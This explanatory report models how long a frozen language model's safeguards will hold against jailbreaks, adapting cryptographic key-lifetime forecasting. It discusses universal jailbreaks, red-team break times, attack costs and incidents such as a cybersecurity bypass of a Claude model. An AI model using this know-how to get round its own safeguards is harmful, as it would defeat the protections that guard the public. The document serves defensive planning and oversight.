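# Forecasting how long a deployed AI model's safeguards will hold

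## What a service life for safeguards means

Companies that offer large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, fit them with safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. People who want that help look for ways around the safeguards, and their tools keep improving while the model often stays the same. A company may sell one version for two years or more, so safeguards that passed their tests in the first month must still withstand the attacks people can mount two years later. The service life of the safeguards is how long they withstand attacks, and forecasting means estimating that time in advance.

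Suppose that in August 2024 a business built a customer-service assistant on the 6 August version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI will shut that version down on 14 January 2027, about 29 months after the date in its name. Customers of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed its shutdown date as 23 October 2026, 40 months after June 2023.

It makes sense for the business to keep using the same version, because it has fitted its instructions to that version and checked the results, and a newer one might answer differently. Developers encourage this. Anthropic, which makes Claude, recommends that customers name a specific version in production "to ensure consistent behavior". OpenAI regularly points the name chat-latest to newer models, but in its *Changelog* it recommends the GPT-6.2 family for production instead.

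Attackers can keep improving their methods after a model is deployed. In August 2024, someone probing that GPT-4o version had the attack methods of the day and whatever models could help search for weaknesses. By December 2026, the same person can use two more years of published methods and have models far stronger than the target do much of the searching, including some that anyone can download and run without a company monitoring their use.

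### What freezes with the model and what does not

According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers usually combine measures from training, deployment and monitoring after release, so that one failure does less damage. This strategy is called defence in depth.

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which developers adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it declines dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveys methods for doing this in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). They include fine-tuning the model on examples of refusals and rewarding it for answers that human raters prefer. The Forum treats it as an open question whether such methods can be made reliably robust.

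Filters, or classifiers, are smaller AI systems that check the model's requests and answers and step in when either looks harmful. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has several. When one of them flags a biology question, the request goes to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

Monitoring is the outermost layer, and it covers accounts over time as well as single messages. In an example from GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a user who repeatedly triggers an input filter gets a high-risk flag, and may then get a warning, reduced access or a ban. Monitoring also reveals attacks the developer had not seen before.

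Refusal training freezes with the weights. The other layers need not. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* the company promises customers that it will not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and that any updated model will get a new name. It also warns them that the machinery around the model can change, including the safety classifiers and the router that directs requests. A frozen model is therefore a version whose weights no longer change, though the filters around it may. A legacy version is a frozen model that its developer still offers after releasing a successor, like the GPT-4o of August 2024. (OpenAI uses the word a little differently, for models and endpoints that no longer receive updates.)

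Anthropic tightened one of Fable 5's filters and narrowed another in the model's first two months. Within days of its release on 9 June, Amazon researchers had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, which blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers got the same model back with a different filter, which raised more false alarms on ordinary coding and debugging. In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier by rewriting its rules and retraining it, which cut the number of biology requests going to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful content, but a forecaster cannot assume that every update makes an attack harder. A forecaster also cannot assume that updates will continue, because a developer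 may have little interest in working on a version it has already replaced.

All of this applies to closed models, such as GPT-4o and Fable 5, which a company keeps on its own servers and lets people use through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3. The UK AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, found these models much harder to protect. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that basic techniques that need few resources can remove trained-in refusals, that users can switch off any filters, and that the developer cannot patch a copy it no longer hosts. An open-weight model's safeguards therefore have little service life to forecast. Open-weight models matter to the forecast for closed ones mainly because attackers can use them as tools.

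### Jailbreaks and how testers count them

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. A narrow jailbreak is of limited use because it may get a model to explain one forbidden procedure but fail on the next question. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests, so an attacker can reuse it. The early "Do Anything Now" text, which circulated after the launch of ChatGPT, was universal because people could attach it to almost any forbidden question and get an answer.

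The distinction matters because causing serious harm usually takes more than one answer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK institute's testing, Davies (2025) compared a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information over the many exchanges that a harmful project requires. A screenshot of a model saying something offensive is weak evidence that a jailbreak can do this.

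Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a real answer within a set number of tries. In *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak attacks, OpenAI's o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted best, and the lowest average rate was about 17%. Such an average is hard to interpret because it covers many attacks, while a real attacker would pick whichever works best. The rate also depends on the number of tries. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of a hundred tries would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

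A red team attacks a system on the defender's behalf to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. The UK institute's red team poses as malicious users and records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. That time rose from 10 minutes for one model to over 7 hours for another released six months later. Davies calls this "a pretty rough metric", but for forecasting it has an advantage over a success rate because hours of expert work can be converted into a price.

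### How long they will hold, and how long they need to

The attainable service life of a model's safeguards is the period during which a universal jailbreak costs more than the attackers they are meant to stop would spend. It makes little sense to measure the time until safeguards become breakable, because the UK institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. But the cost of a jailbreak varies widely between models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models, and the estimates differed more than a hundredfold.

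The required life is a separate quantity. It is how long the safeguards must hold because breaking them would still add to the harm attackers can do. It ends when attackers can get the same help elsewhere, or when defenders have made that help useless. Anthropic's draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model could have found the flaw at that date, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even with identical model output, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

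Anthropic applied this reasoning to its own jailbreak incident in June. When it tested the Amazon findings, several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had. By that account, the required life for this one behaviour had ended before Fable 5 went on sale. But Anthropic was judging its own case, and the severity was still in dispute in late June, when *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reviewed the episode. For biology, Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities that were not available anywhere else. The required life of a model's safeguards can therefore be near zero for one kind of help and long for another.

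Defenders can also shorten the time safeguards need to last. The UK institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders know of or anticipate a capability and when malicious users can put it to practical use. Safeguards on the most capable models lengthen this period, which governments and companies can use to prepare. The institute does not expect safeguards to prevent misuse permanently, because the cost of building a model with any given capability has historically fallen fast.

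How long a model's safeguards will hold matters in comparison with how long it will take for the help they guard to become freely available elsewhere. Cryptographers make a similar comparison when they choose an encryption key that will stay secure for as long as the data must stay secret. If the safeguards will hold for eighteen months and the help will be freely available in twelve, they will last longer than they are needed. If they will hold for only twelve months and the help will be freely available in eighteen, attackers will have six months in which breaking the safeguards gives them something they could not find elsewhere.

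The two periods are not independent. A better open-weight model gives attackers a stronger tool, which brings forward the date when the safeguards break. It may also make the guarded capability available to anyone, which brings forward the date when a break stops mattering. The effect of fast AI progress on whether safeguards last long enough therefore depends on which of the two dates moves further.

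### Why a release-day test goes out of date

A test on release day measures the safeguards against the attacks that the testers know on that day. CNAS describes how quickly the known attacks can change. In January 2026 Anthropic reported a defence that had yielded no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. In February the UK institute published a new automated attack method, the strongest so far against closed models, and in April its testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. These results show that a long run of failed attacks is little evidence that safeguards will withstand a method nobody has invented yet, although they come from different companies' systems and so do not show one system's safeguards weakening over time.

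Tests also rely on familiar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten filter models on a mixture of published and newly written prompts. The best overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% of the full set correctly but only 33.8% of the new prompts. The model may have been overfitted to public test sets, or its training data may have included them. Either way, the overall score overstated how well it would do against attackers who write new prompts, and a model in service for two years will face many such attackers.

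Changes on the defender's side can also weaken a safeguard, and a business can cause this without changing the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) includes the case of a defence that works at deployment but degrades once new documents are added to the collection an application searches for its answers.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers reassess their safeguards regularly, because safeguards that were strong enough at deployment may not stay so as new jailbreaks develop. The institute also lists outsiders' discovery of new ways round safeguards among the events after a release that can affect what a model will do for its users. Davies has seen attackers respond to each improvement in defence with something more sophisticated, and expects this to continue. Regular retesting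 shows whether safeguards still work, but forecasting how long they will hold also requires someone to attack the same unchanged target repeatedly with better and better tools, and measure how fast the resources needed to break it fall.

### Who would use the estimate

Developers first need an estimate of how long a model's safeguards will last when they decide whether those safeguards are good enough for release. The last step in the UK AI Security Institute's procedure is a written justification that the safeguards meet their requirements and will continue to do so over time. Saying that they will continue to do so is a claim about lifetime, even if it includes no number. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a later paper by the institute's researchers, gives a draft example of such a justification. A developer would also use the estimate to decide when to withdraw a model. OpenAI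 gives customers at least six months' notice before it stops serving a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. To keep to the normal schedule, it would have to predict a dangerous break in the safeguards six months ahead.

A business that builds on a model has a less obvious stake. Attackers may never touch its product, because they can open their own accounts and attack the same version directly, but the response to an attack still affects the business. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Developers had been building on it for three days, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the blackout as "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for them. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government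 standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that access returned on 1 July with the stricter filter in place. An estimate of how long a model's safeguards will hold could help a business decide which version to build on, when to budget for a move, and whether to keep a second model ready.

Regulators must decide how quickly and forcefully to respond to a jailbreak. CNAS wants the US government to match its response to the jailbreak's severity, with options ranging from patching the flaw to checking users' identity to cutting off public access. An estimate of the required life would help regulators choose among these. A jailbreak hardly justifies taking a model offline if free tools will be able to do the same things next month, but it might if they will take two years to catch up. Regulators could also use the attainable life to decide how often to require retests. There is little data for either estimate.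 *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes an independent clearinghouse that would publish, for each model, how often researchers find jailbreaks, how severe they are and how long the fixes take. At present, developers grade jailbreak reports themselves, often by rules they do not publish.

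## How cryptographers estimate how long a key will last

An encryption key, like a frozen model, can stay the same for years while attackers get faster computers and better methods. Cryptographers have had to allow for this since the 1970s. Around 2000, Lenstra and Verheul's *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* set out a method whose forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### Why breaking a key is a matter of work

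A key is a secret number that a computer uses to scramble a message and that the recipient's computer uses to unscramble it. Cryptographers measure its length in bits, the ones and zeros that make it up. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which dates from 1977, uses 56-bit keys. There are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, about 72 quadrillion, and an attacker with enough computers can try them all. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys and therefore the work of trying them.

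*History of Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Smart and Thomé, 2021) reports estimates of what it would cost an attacker to find a key using computers rented from Amazon. In 2018, finding one DES key this way would have cost about $4,500. Finding one 128-bit key of AES, the standard that replaced DES, would have cost about 10²⁵ dollars, roughly a hundred billion times the world's annual economic output.

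DES and AES are symmetric systems, in which the sender and the receiver share one key. In a public-key system, each user publishes one key and keeps a related one secret. In RSA, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find the two primes can work out the secret key. Mathematicians have found much faster ways to do this than trying every candidate, so RSA keys must be much longer than symmetric ones. If trial and error were the best attack, a 112-bit RSA key would be as strong as DES. But in August 1999 a team factored a 512-bit RSA number with about a fiftieth of the computing that a software search for a DES key takes.

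How long a key stays safe depends on how much computing the best known method needs to break it and how much computing an attacker can obtain, both of which change over time.

### Lenstra and Verheul's assumptions

Before 1999, advice on key lengths was scattered through research papers and vendors' documentation, and its basis was often unclear. Giry and Bulens (2020), whose website *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* implements several methods for choosing key lengths, credit Lenstra and Verheul with the first mathematical approach based on concrete parameters. Anyone who disagrees with one of the parameters can change it and recalculate.

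The calculation starts from an amount of computing that was out of attackers' reach at some known date. Lenstra and Verheul (1999), in a summary for businesses titled *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes in Commercial Applications*, based theirs on the history of DES, because they considered it virtually impossible to work one out by listing the likely attackers and their resources. DES came into use in 1977, with a review due every five years, so they assumed that it was good enough for commercial purposes until 1982. Breaking DES takes about 500,000 Mips Years, so on this assumption that much computing was out of a commercial attacker's reach in 1982. A Mips Year is the computing that one VAX 11/780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s, does in a year, and a 1999 PC did 450 Mips Years of computing in a year.

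Cryptographers did not assume that a machine for finding DES keys would cost too much for a government. In 1993 the cryptographer Michael Wiener presented a design for a million-dollar machine that would find a DES key in three and a half hours. After the talk, someone offered him a similar, five-year-old machine for 85% of the price.

From the starting point, the method extrapolates using two trends. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, a version of Moore's law, which comes to a factor of about 100 per decade. Attackers' budgets double every ten years. For budgets, Lenstra and Verheul relied on the US gross national product, which rose from $1,630 billion in 1975 to $7,269 billion in 1995. Together the trends give the amount of computing that is still out of reach in year y:

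IMY(y) = 5 × 10⁵ × 2^(12(y − s)/m) × 2^(t(y − s)/b) Mips Years

IMY stands for "infeasible number of Mips Years". The starting year s is 1982, computing power doubles every m = 18 months, and budgets double every b = 10 years. The variable t is 1, the default, if computing power per dollar doubles every m months, and 0 if attackers get twice the power in that time regardless of cost.

The remaining assumption, about better algorithms, differs from one system to another. Lenstra and Verheul assumed no progress against symmetric ciphers, reasoning that users would abandon any cipher for which someone found a shortcut. For RSA, they assumed that the work needed to break a given key halves every 18 months. That was roughly the pace of the previous 25 years, when mathematicians made more than a dozen substantial improvements to factoring, which helped attackers about as much as better hardware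 did. The results hardly change if one starts from a factorization of 1988 or 1994 instead of the one in 1999.

Elliptic-curve systems, another public-key family, were harder to judge. Attacks on well-chosen curves had barely improved since 1978, but some researchers thought the systems too young to trust. Lenstra and Verheul therefore gave two estimates of the key size needed each year. For 2020, they estimated 161 bits if attacks did not improve and 188 bits if attacks improved as fast as those on RSA. They added that any real advance in attacks might be fatal to elliptic-curve systems, which would make both estimates useless.

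### Working out the row for 2010

In the 28 years from 1982 to 2010, computing power per dollar doubles 28 × 12/18 = 18.67 times and budgets double 2.8 times. That makes 21.47 doublings, or a factor of about 2.9 million. Multiplying 500,000 Mips Years by this factor gives 1.45 × 10¹² Mips Years, the figure in the paper's table. A 1999 PC would need more than three billion years to do that much computing.

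Each extra bit in a symmetric key doubles the work of breaking it, so the key must be 21.47 bits longer than the 56-bit DES key, which rounds up to a total of 78 bits.

RSA takes another step, because factoring methods also improve between 1999 and 2010. At one doubling every 18 months, they become 2^7.33, or about 161, times as effective. An RSA key for 2010 must therefore require 161 × 1.45 × 10¹² Mips Years with the methods of 1999, which is about 2.3 × 10¹⁴. The 512-bit key took just under 10⁴, so the new one has to be about 23 billion times harder. To turn this ratio into a length, Lenstra and Verheul used the estimated running time of the number field sieve, the fastest factoring method published. For a number n it is proportional to

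L[n] = exp(1.9229 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

A key needs at least 1,369 bits for L to reach 23 billion times its value at 512 bits, as in the table. Without the allowance for better algorithms, about 1,140 bits would be enough.

By the same arithmetic, a symmetric key of fixed length loses one bit of its security margin about every 16 months. Against RSA, attackers' effective capability doubles about every eight months, because they gain from hardware, budgets and algorithms at once.

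Readers can also use the table to find the last year in which a given key is adequate, which for a 1,024-bit RSA key is 2002. This means that until 2002 the key offers at least the protection that DES offered in 1982. Lenstra and Verheul warned against concluding that such keys would be unsafe from 2003, since a careful user stops relying on a system well before believing that anyone can break it.

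The size of that cushion is a matter of judgment, and it greatly affects the answer. A company that had been content with DES until 1995 could get by in 2005 with a 64-bit symmetric key instead of 74 bits, and with an 879-bit RSA key instead of 1,149 bits. The answer also depends on whether the effort to break a key is measured in computing or in money. Special chips make a search for DES keys cheap, but Lenstra and Verheul knew of nothing comparable for factoring. They estimated that a unit of computing cost up to 2,600 times as much on ordinary PCs as on such chips. If two keys count as equally strong when they cost the same to break, the RSA key for 2010 shrinks from 1,369 bits to 1,056. Lenstra and Verheul called the factor of 2,600 questionable and preferred to measure computing, because prices depend on subjective choices that change over time.

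### How an estimate becomes a deadline

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the rules for cryptography in federal agencies, and many companies follow them. It usually withdraws an algorithm or key length in two stages. When NIST deprecates one, agencies may still use it but must accept some risk. When NIST disallows it, they may not use it to protect anything new. (AI companies use "deprecate" differently, for the announcement that a model will be withdrawn.)

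In its January 2011 schedule, NIST accepted signatures made with 1,024-bit RSA keys through 2010, deprecated them from 2011 through 2013, and disallowed them after that, though agencies could still verify old signatures. NIST's November 2024 draft transition plan would deprecate 2,048-bit keys after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. These dates are close to those in the version of Lenstra and Verheul's table that measures attacks by their cost, where 1,024 bits are enough for 2009 and 2,016 bits for 2030.

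The 2035 date has a different origin and applies to RSA and elliptic-curve keys of every length. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. No existing machine is big or reliable enough, but if someone builds one that is, longer RSA keys will hardly help. Lenstra and Verheul left quantum computers out of their calculation. NIST has instead published standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve quickly, and has set a schedule for agencies to finish moving to it.

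In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that moved the federal deadline for migrating to quantum-resistant encryption from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) gives the deadline as 2031. The order may contain both dates, according to *Quantum Threat to Encryption is Now a Federal Procurement Issue*, a press release from the security vendor Qtonic Quantum. Three days after the order, the White House budget office told agencies to migrate in phases and submit their plans, according to *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* (Kelley, 2026).

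Deadlines have to fall well before the expected break, for a reason that the mathematician Michele Mosca put into an inequality. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to move to new cryptography, and z the number of years until someone can break the old kind. There is a problem if

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for ten years, needs five years to replace its encryption, and expects its current encryption to be broken in twelve years. Records it sends under the old system at the end of year five must stay secret until year fifteen, but an attacker who copied them can read them from year twelve. To prevent this, the hospital needed to start replacing its encryption three years ago.

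The inequality assumes that attackers store encrypted data they cannot yet read. In a December 2026 advisory quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" to read later. Keys that only prove identity are less exposed. Someone who breaks a login key in 2040 cannot go back and log in today, so x is close to zero and only the migration time counts.

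Migrating away from a weakened algorithm can take many years. MD5 is a hash function, a procedure that condenses any file into a short fingerprint, and electronic signature systems sign that fingerprint instead of the whole file. Hans Dobbertin found a flaw in part of MD5 in 1996, and cryptographers began advising against using it. Smart and Thomé recount that it stayed in wide use anyway, and that in 2012, sixteen years after the first warning, the Flame malware exploited MD5's weaknesses to attack Microsoft's operating systems.

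### What the forecasts got right

Cryptography's most famous failed forecast appeared in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column in August 1977. The column presented a message encrypted with a 129-digit RSA key, now called RSA-129, along with an estimate by Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland factored RSA-129 in 1994, using computers lent by more than 600 volunteers.

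The estimate was wrong mainly because it assumed a slow way of factoring. The 1978 paper in which Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced RSA contains a formula based on a faster method. For a machine that does a million steps a second, the formula gives about 23,000 years for 129 digits and 74 years for 100 digits. Lenstra and Verheul put the actual work at 5,000 Mips Years for the 129-digit number in 1994 and 30 Mips Years for the first 100-digit factorization in 1988. The comparison is loose because a step in the formula is not the same as a machine instruction, but the 1978 estimates were too high by a factor of perhaps two to five. Smart and Thomé take the 100-digit case, in which a number thought to need a century of computing withstood attack for barely ten years, as a lesson in how tricky it is to estimate hardness. The work figures suggest a narrower lesson, that the formula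 predicted the amount of computing fairly well but "74 years" was not a forecast of when the number would be factored, because by 1988 many faster machines could share the job.

Lenstra and Verheul's method forecasts how much computing power attackers will have. One can test the growth rates it assumes for hardware, budgets and algorithms by projecting forward from the 512-bit factorization of 1999 and comparing the result with the public factoring records that Smart and Thomé list up to February 2020.

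| Year | Largest RSA number factored in public | Size reached at the assumed growth rates | Size the paper recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 576 bits | about 620 bits | 1,068 bits |
| 2005 | 663 bits | about 680 bits | 1,149 bits |
| 2009 | 768 bits | about 810 bits | 1,323 bits |
| 2020 | 829 bits | about 1,230 bits | 1,881 bits |

The growth rates predicted progress well for ten years. The 768-bit record of December 2009 came a year or two later than they imply. Progress then fell far behind the predictions, and the 829-bit record of February 2020 came about ten years late. No public factorization has come near the recommended sizes, so users who followed the table were safe from every attack on this list.

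Part of the shortfall comes from hardware. Lenstra and Verheul mentioned that some people expected Moore's law to end around 2012. Between 2012 and 2018, the estimated price of finding a DES key on Amazon's computers fell from $14,700 to $4,500, halving about every three and a half years. That is less than half as fast as Lenstra and Verheul had assumed. The records may also understate what attackers can do. Since the 1980s, academic teams have mostly tried to factor the largest number they can with free computing time, while a government or a criminal organization could pay for more.

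The history of machines for breaking DES gives a second test. In 1980 Whitfield Diffie estimated that a $50 million machine would find a DES key in two days. At the assumed rate of progress, his estimate implies that a $1 million machine would take about six hours in 1993, and Wiener's design of that year needed three and a half. But the machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built in 1998 was about 24 times slower than further extrapolation suggests. Lenstra and Verheul attribute this to the machine's small scale. They put its cost at $130,000 and say that, at that size, doubling the budget would have quadrupled the performance.

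Most of these errors made attackers look stronger than they were. Lenstra and Verheul meant their key sizes as lower bounds and deliberately and systematically underestimated the effort of an attack, because a key that is somewhat too long does little harm. Tripling the length of an RSA key makes operations 9 to 27 times slower, but they expected faster processors to make up for that within a few years.

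### Sudden breaks

These estimates account for gradual progress, not for a new kind of attack that suddenly reduces the work needed to break a system. Lenstra and Verheul conceded at the start of their paper that "a single bright idea" could defeat their approach. They cited the popular systems based on the knapsack problem, which a new type of attack wiped out in the 1980s, and one class of elliptic curves, which three groups independently showed was easy to break in the late 1990s. They therefore covered only systems for which people thought such a break unlikely.

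SHA-1, the hash function cryptographers recommended after MD5, is a case between gradual decline and sudden collapse. Its fingerprints are 160 bits long. A forger needs a collision, which is two files with the same fingerprint, and finding one without a shortcut takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts. Lenstra and Verheul's table lists 160-bit hashes as adequate until 2013. In 2005 a team led by Xiaoyun Wang announced a method that needed about 2⁶⁹ attempts, roughly 2,000 times fewer. At the growth rates Lenstra and Verheul assumed, attackers would have needed about 14 years of better hardware and bigger budgets to gain that much, so the last adequate year became 1999 instead of 2013.

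Nobody could carry out the attack in 2005, however, and its cost then fell gradually enough to forecast. In 2012 the security writer Bruce Schneier published an estimate by Jesse Walker of Intel that a SHA-1 collision would cost about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. This estimate was too high. In October 2015 Marc Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin put the cost at $75,000 to $120,000, after finding that graphics processors could do the work efficiently. A team from the Dutch research institute CWI and Google produced the first collision in February 2017, so users who acted on the 2005 warning had more than a decade to replace SHA-1. By 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin could make a more dangerous kind of collision, in which the forger chooses how both files begin, for less than $100,000. NIST had disallowed SHA-1 for new signatures after 2013, three years before the first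 collision, and it plans to end all remaining uses by the end of 2030.

Users of other systems had much less time. One family of schemes relied on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms in binary fields. In 2012 the best method for doing this dated from 1984 and had improved only slightly, in 2002, so a forecaster would have had good reason to expect little further progress. In February 2013 Antoine Joux announced a better algorithm and solved the problem in a field of 1,778 bits, far above earlier records. Joux and a rival team led by Robert Granger then broke each other's records almost monthly, reaching 4,080 bits in March, 6,120 in April and 9,234 the following January. According to Smart and Thomé, this destroyed the whole area within a year.

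SIKE, a post-quantum system built on maps between elliptic curves, was broken even faster. Its basic idea dated from 2011. On 5 July 2022, NIST advanced it to the fourth round of its competition for new standards. Before the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack that used a theorem from 1997 to recover a key in about an hour on a single processor core. The version they broke was meant to be as strong as 128-bit AES. Under Lenstra and Verheul's settings, a 128-bit symmetric key is adequate until about 2075. No plausible change to the growth rates would have moved that date to 2022, because the method takes the best known attack as given and forecasts only how far its cost will fall.

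Most of these collapses happened to systems that were fairly young or had unusual mathematical structure. RSA and ordinary elliptic curves have had far fewer surprises. Smart and Thomé find it remarkable that attacks on code-based cryptography, which Robert McEliece proposed in 1978, have stayed roughly the same for forty years. Surviving long study is thus some evidence that a system won't break suddenly, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the public sees only published attacks. Lenstra and Verheul thought it safe to assume that unpublished work was many years ahead of published work.

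It also matters who studies a scheme, and researchers now use AI models to look for attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. They also found a better attack on a simplified version of AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The HAWK attack takes only a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, according to the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), so anyone can confirm it by running the code.

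In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

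They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot calculate how much easier an attack has become, or tell whether this resembles SHA-1 in 2005 or something worse. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that it concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves. If so, the weaknesses are in systems that researchers have studied in public for about forty years or more. For at least some months, two companies knew of attacks that no forecast based on published work could have included.

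In Mosca's terms, the news may have shortened z, the time until a break. Nothing can change x for data that attackers have already copied, so organizations can only shorten y, the time that migration takes. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Google had already set a deadline of 2029. Otto reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Otto also reports that the NSA has told the operators of those systems to list the public-key algorithms they use and to decide what to do about equipment they cannot update.

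The replacements may have weaknesses too. In the same week, Anthropic published separate results that weaken the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the main post-quantum standards. The results do not come close to a practical break, but the company is now "somewhat less confident" in both standards over the long run. Security officials and vendors have responded by stressing crypto-agility, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly wherever it is used. An organization that can replace an algorithm in months needs a much less accurate forecast than one that takes ten years.

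## Applying the key-lifetime calculation to a language model

A forecaster can adapt Lenstra and Verheul's method to a language model's safeguards by estimating the cost of finding a jailbreak instead of the computing needed for an attack.

### Attainable life

The calculation needs three numbers. C is today's break cost, the cheapest total cost, in money or expert time, of finding a universal jailbreak for a frozen model. B is the attacker budget, the most that the attackers one wants to stop would spend on a break. The cost-halving time, h, is how long it takes for the break cost to fall by half. If the cost falls steadily, then after t months it is

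C × 2^(−t/h)

The safeguards stop holding against these attackers when the cost has fallen to B, so

attainable life = h × log₂(C/B)

The logarithm is the number of times the cost must halve before the attackers can afford a break.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a universal jailbreak costs $64,000 today, that the attackers would spend up to $2,000, and that the cost halves every six months. The cost is 32 (2⁵) times the budget, so it must halve five times to reach $2,000, which takes 30 months.

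The answer is much less sensitive to C than to h. Doubling the break cost to $128,000 adds six months, but if the cost halves every three months instead of every six, the original 30 months become 15. The answer also depends on the attacker's budget. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Against a novice who would spend nearly all of that, the original 30 months fall to under seven.

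If C is already below B, the attainable life is zero. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI Security Leaderboard* that finding a universal jailbreak with their toolkit cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026. Someone with $2,000 and the same tools could have afforded either.

Lenstra and Verheul tracked hardware, budgets and algorithms separately, and a forecaster can likewise calculate h from separate trends. If stronger attack models alone would halve the break cost every nine months, and new published methods alone would halve it every 18, together they would halve it every six, because 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6. This counts some progress twice if the stronger models produced the new methods. Budget growth adds another term to this sum, so if B doubles every ten years, as Lenstra and Verheul assumed, the 30 months in the example become about 28 and a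 half.

Cryptographers mostly run the calculation in the other direction, to find a key long enough for a given year. For safeguards, the equivalent is the break cost a model needs on release day to last for a required life R:

C = B × 2^(R/h)

With the same budget and halving time, safeguards that must last 40 months need a break cost of about $203,000 on release day. To reach this figure, a developer has to change the safeguards and test them again to see how much the break cost rose, whereas a cryptographer can set the length of a key directly.

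### Required life for two kinds of harm

The required life depends on what the attackers want. Some want the model's knowledge, such as help with a weapon or with finding flaws in software. They have little need to break a closed model once an open-weight model is equally capable, because they can download that one and remove its safeguards. Measured from the closed model's release, the required life is then roughly

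required life = open-weight lag + switching delay

The open-weight lag is the time until someone releases an open-weight model of equal capability. The switching delay is the time attackers take to hear of that model and get it working. If the lag were ten months and the delay two, safeguards that hold for 30 months would last 18 months longer than necessary. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimated that leading closed models were less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks.)

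A model that matches another's benchmark scores may still be a poor substitute for it on a particular harmful task. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical analysis of whether to release a model's weights, Commey (2026) defines the relevant date as when a given actor can first use an "adequate substitute" for a specified capability. For example, a free model might be adequate for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion on its own.

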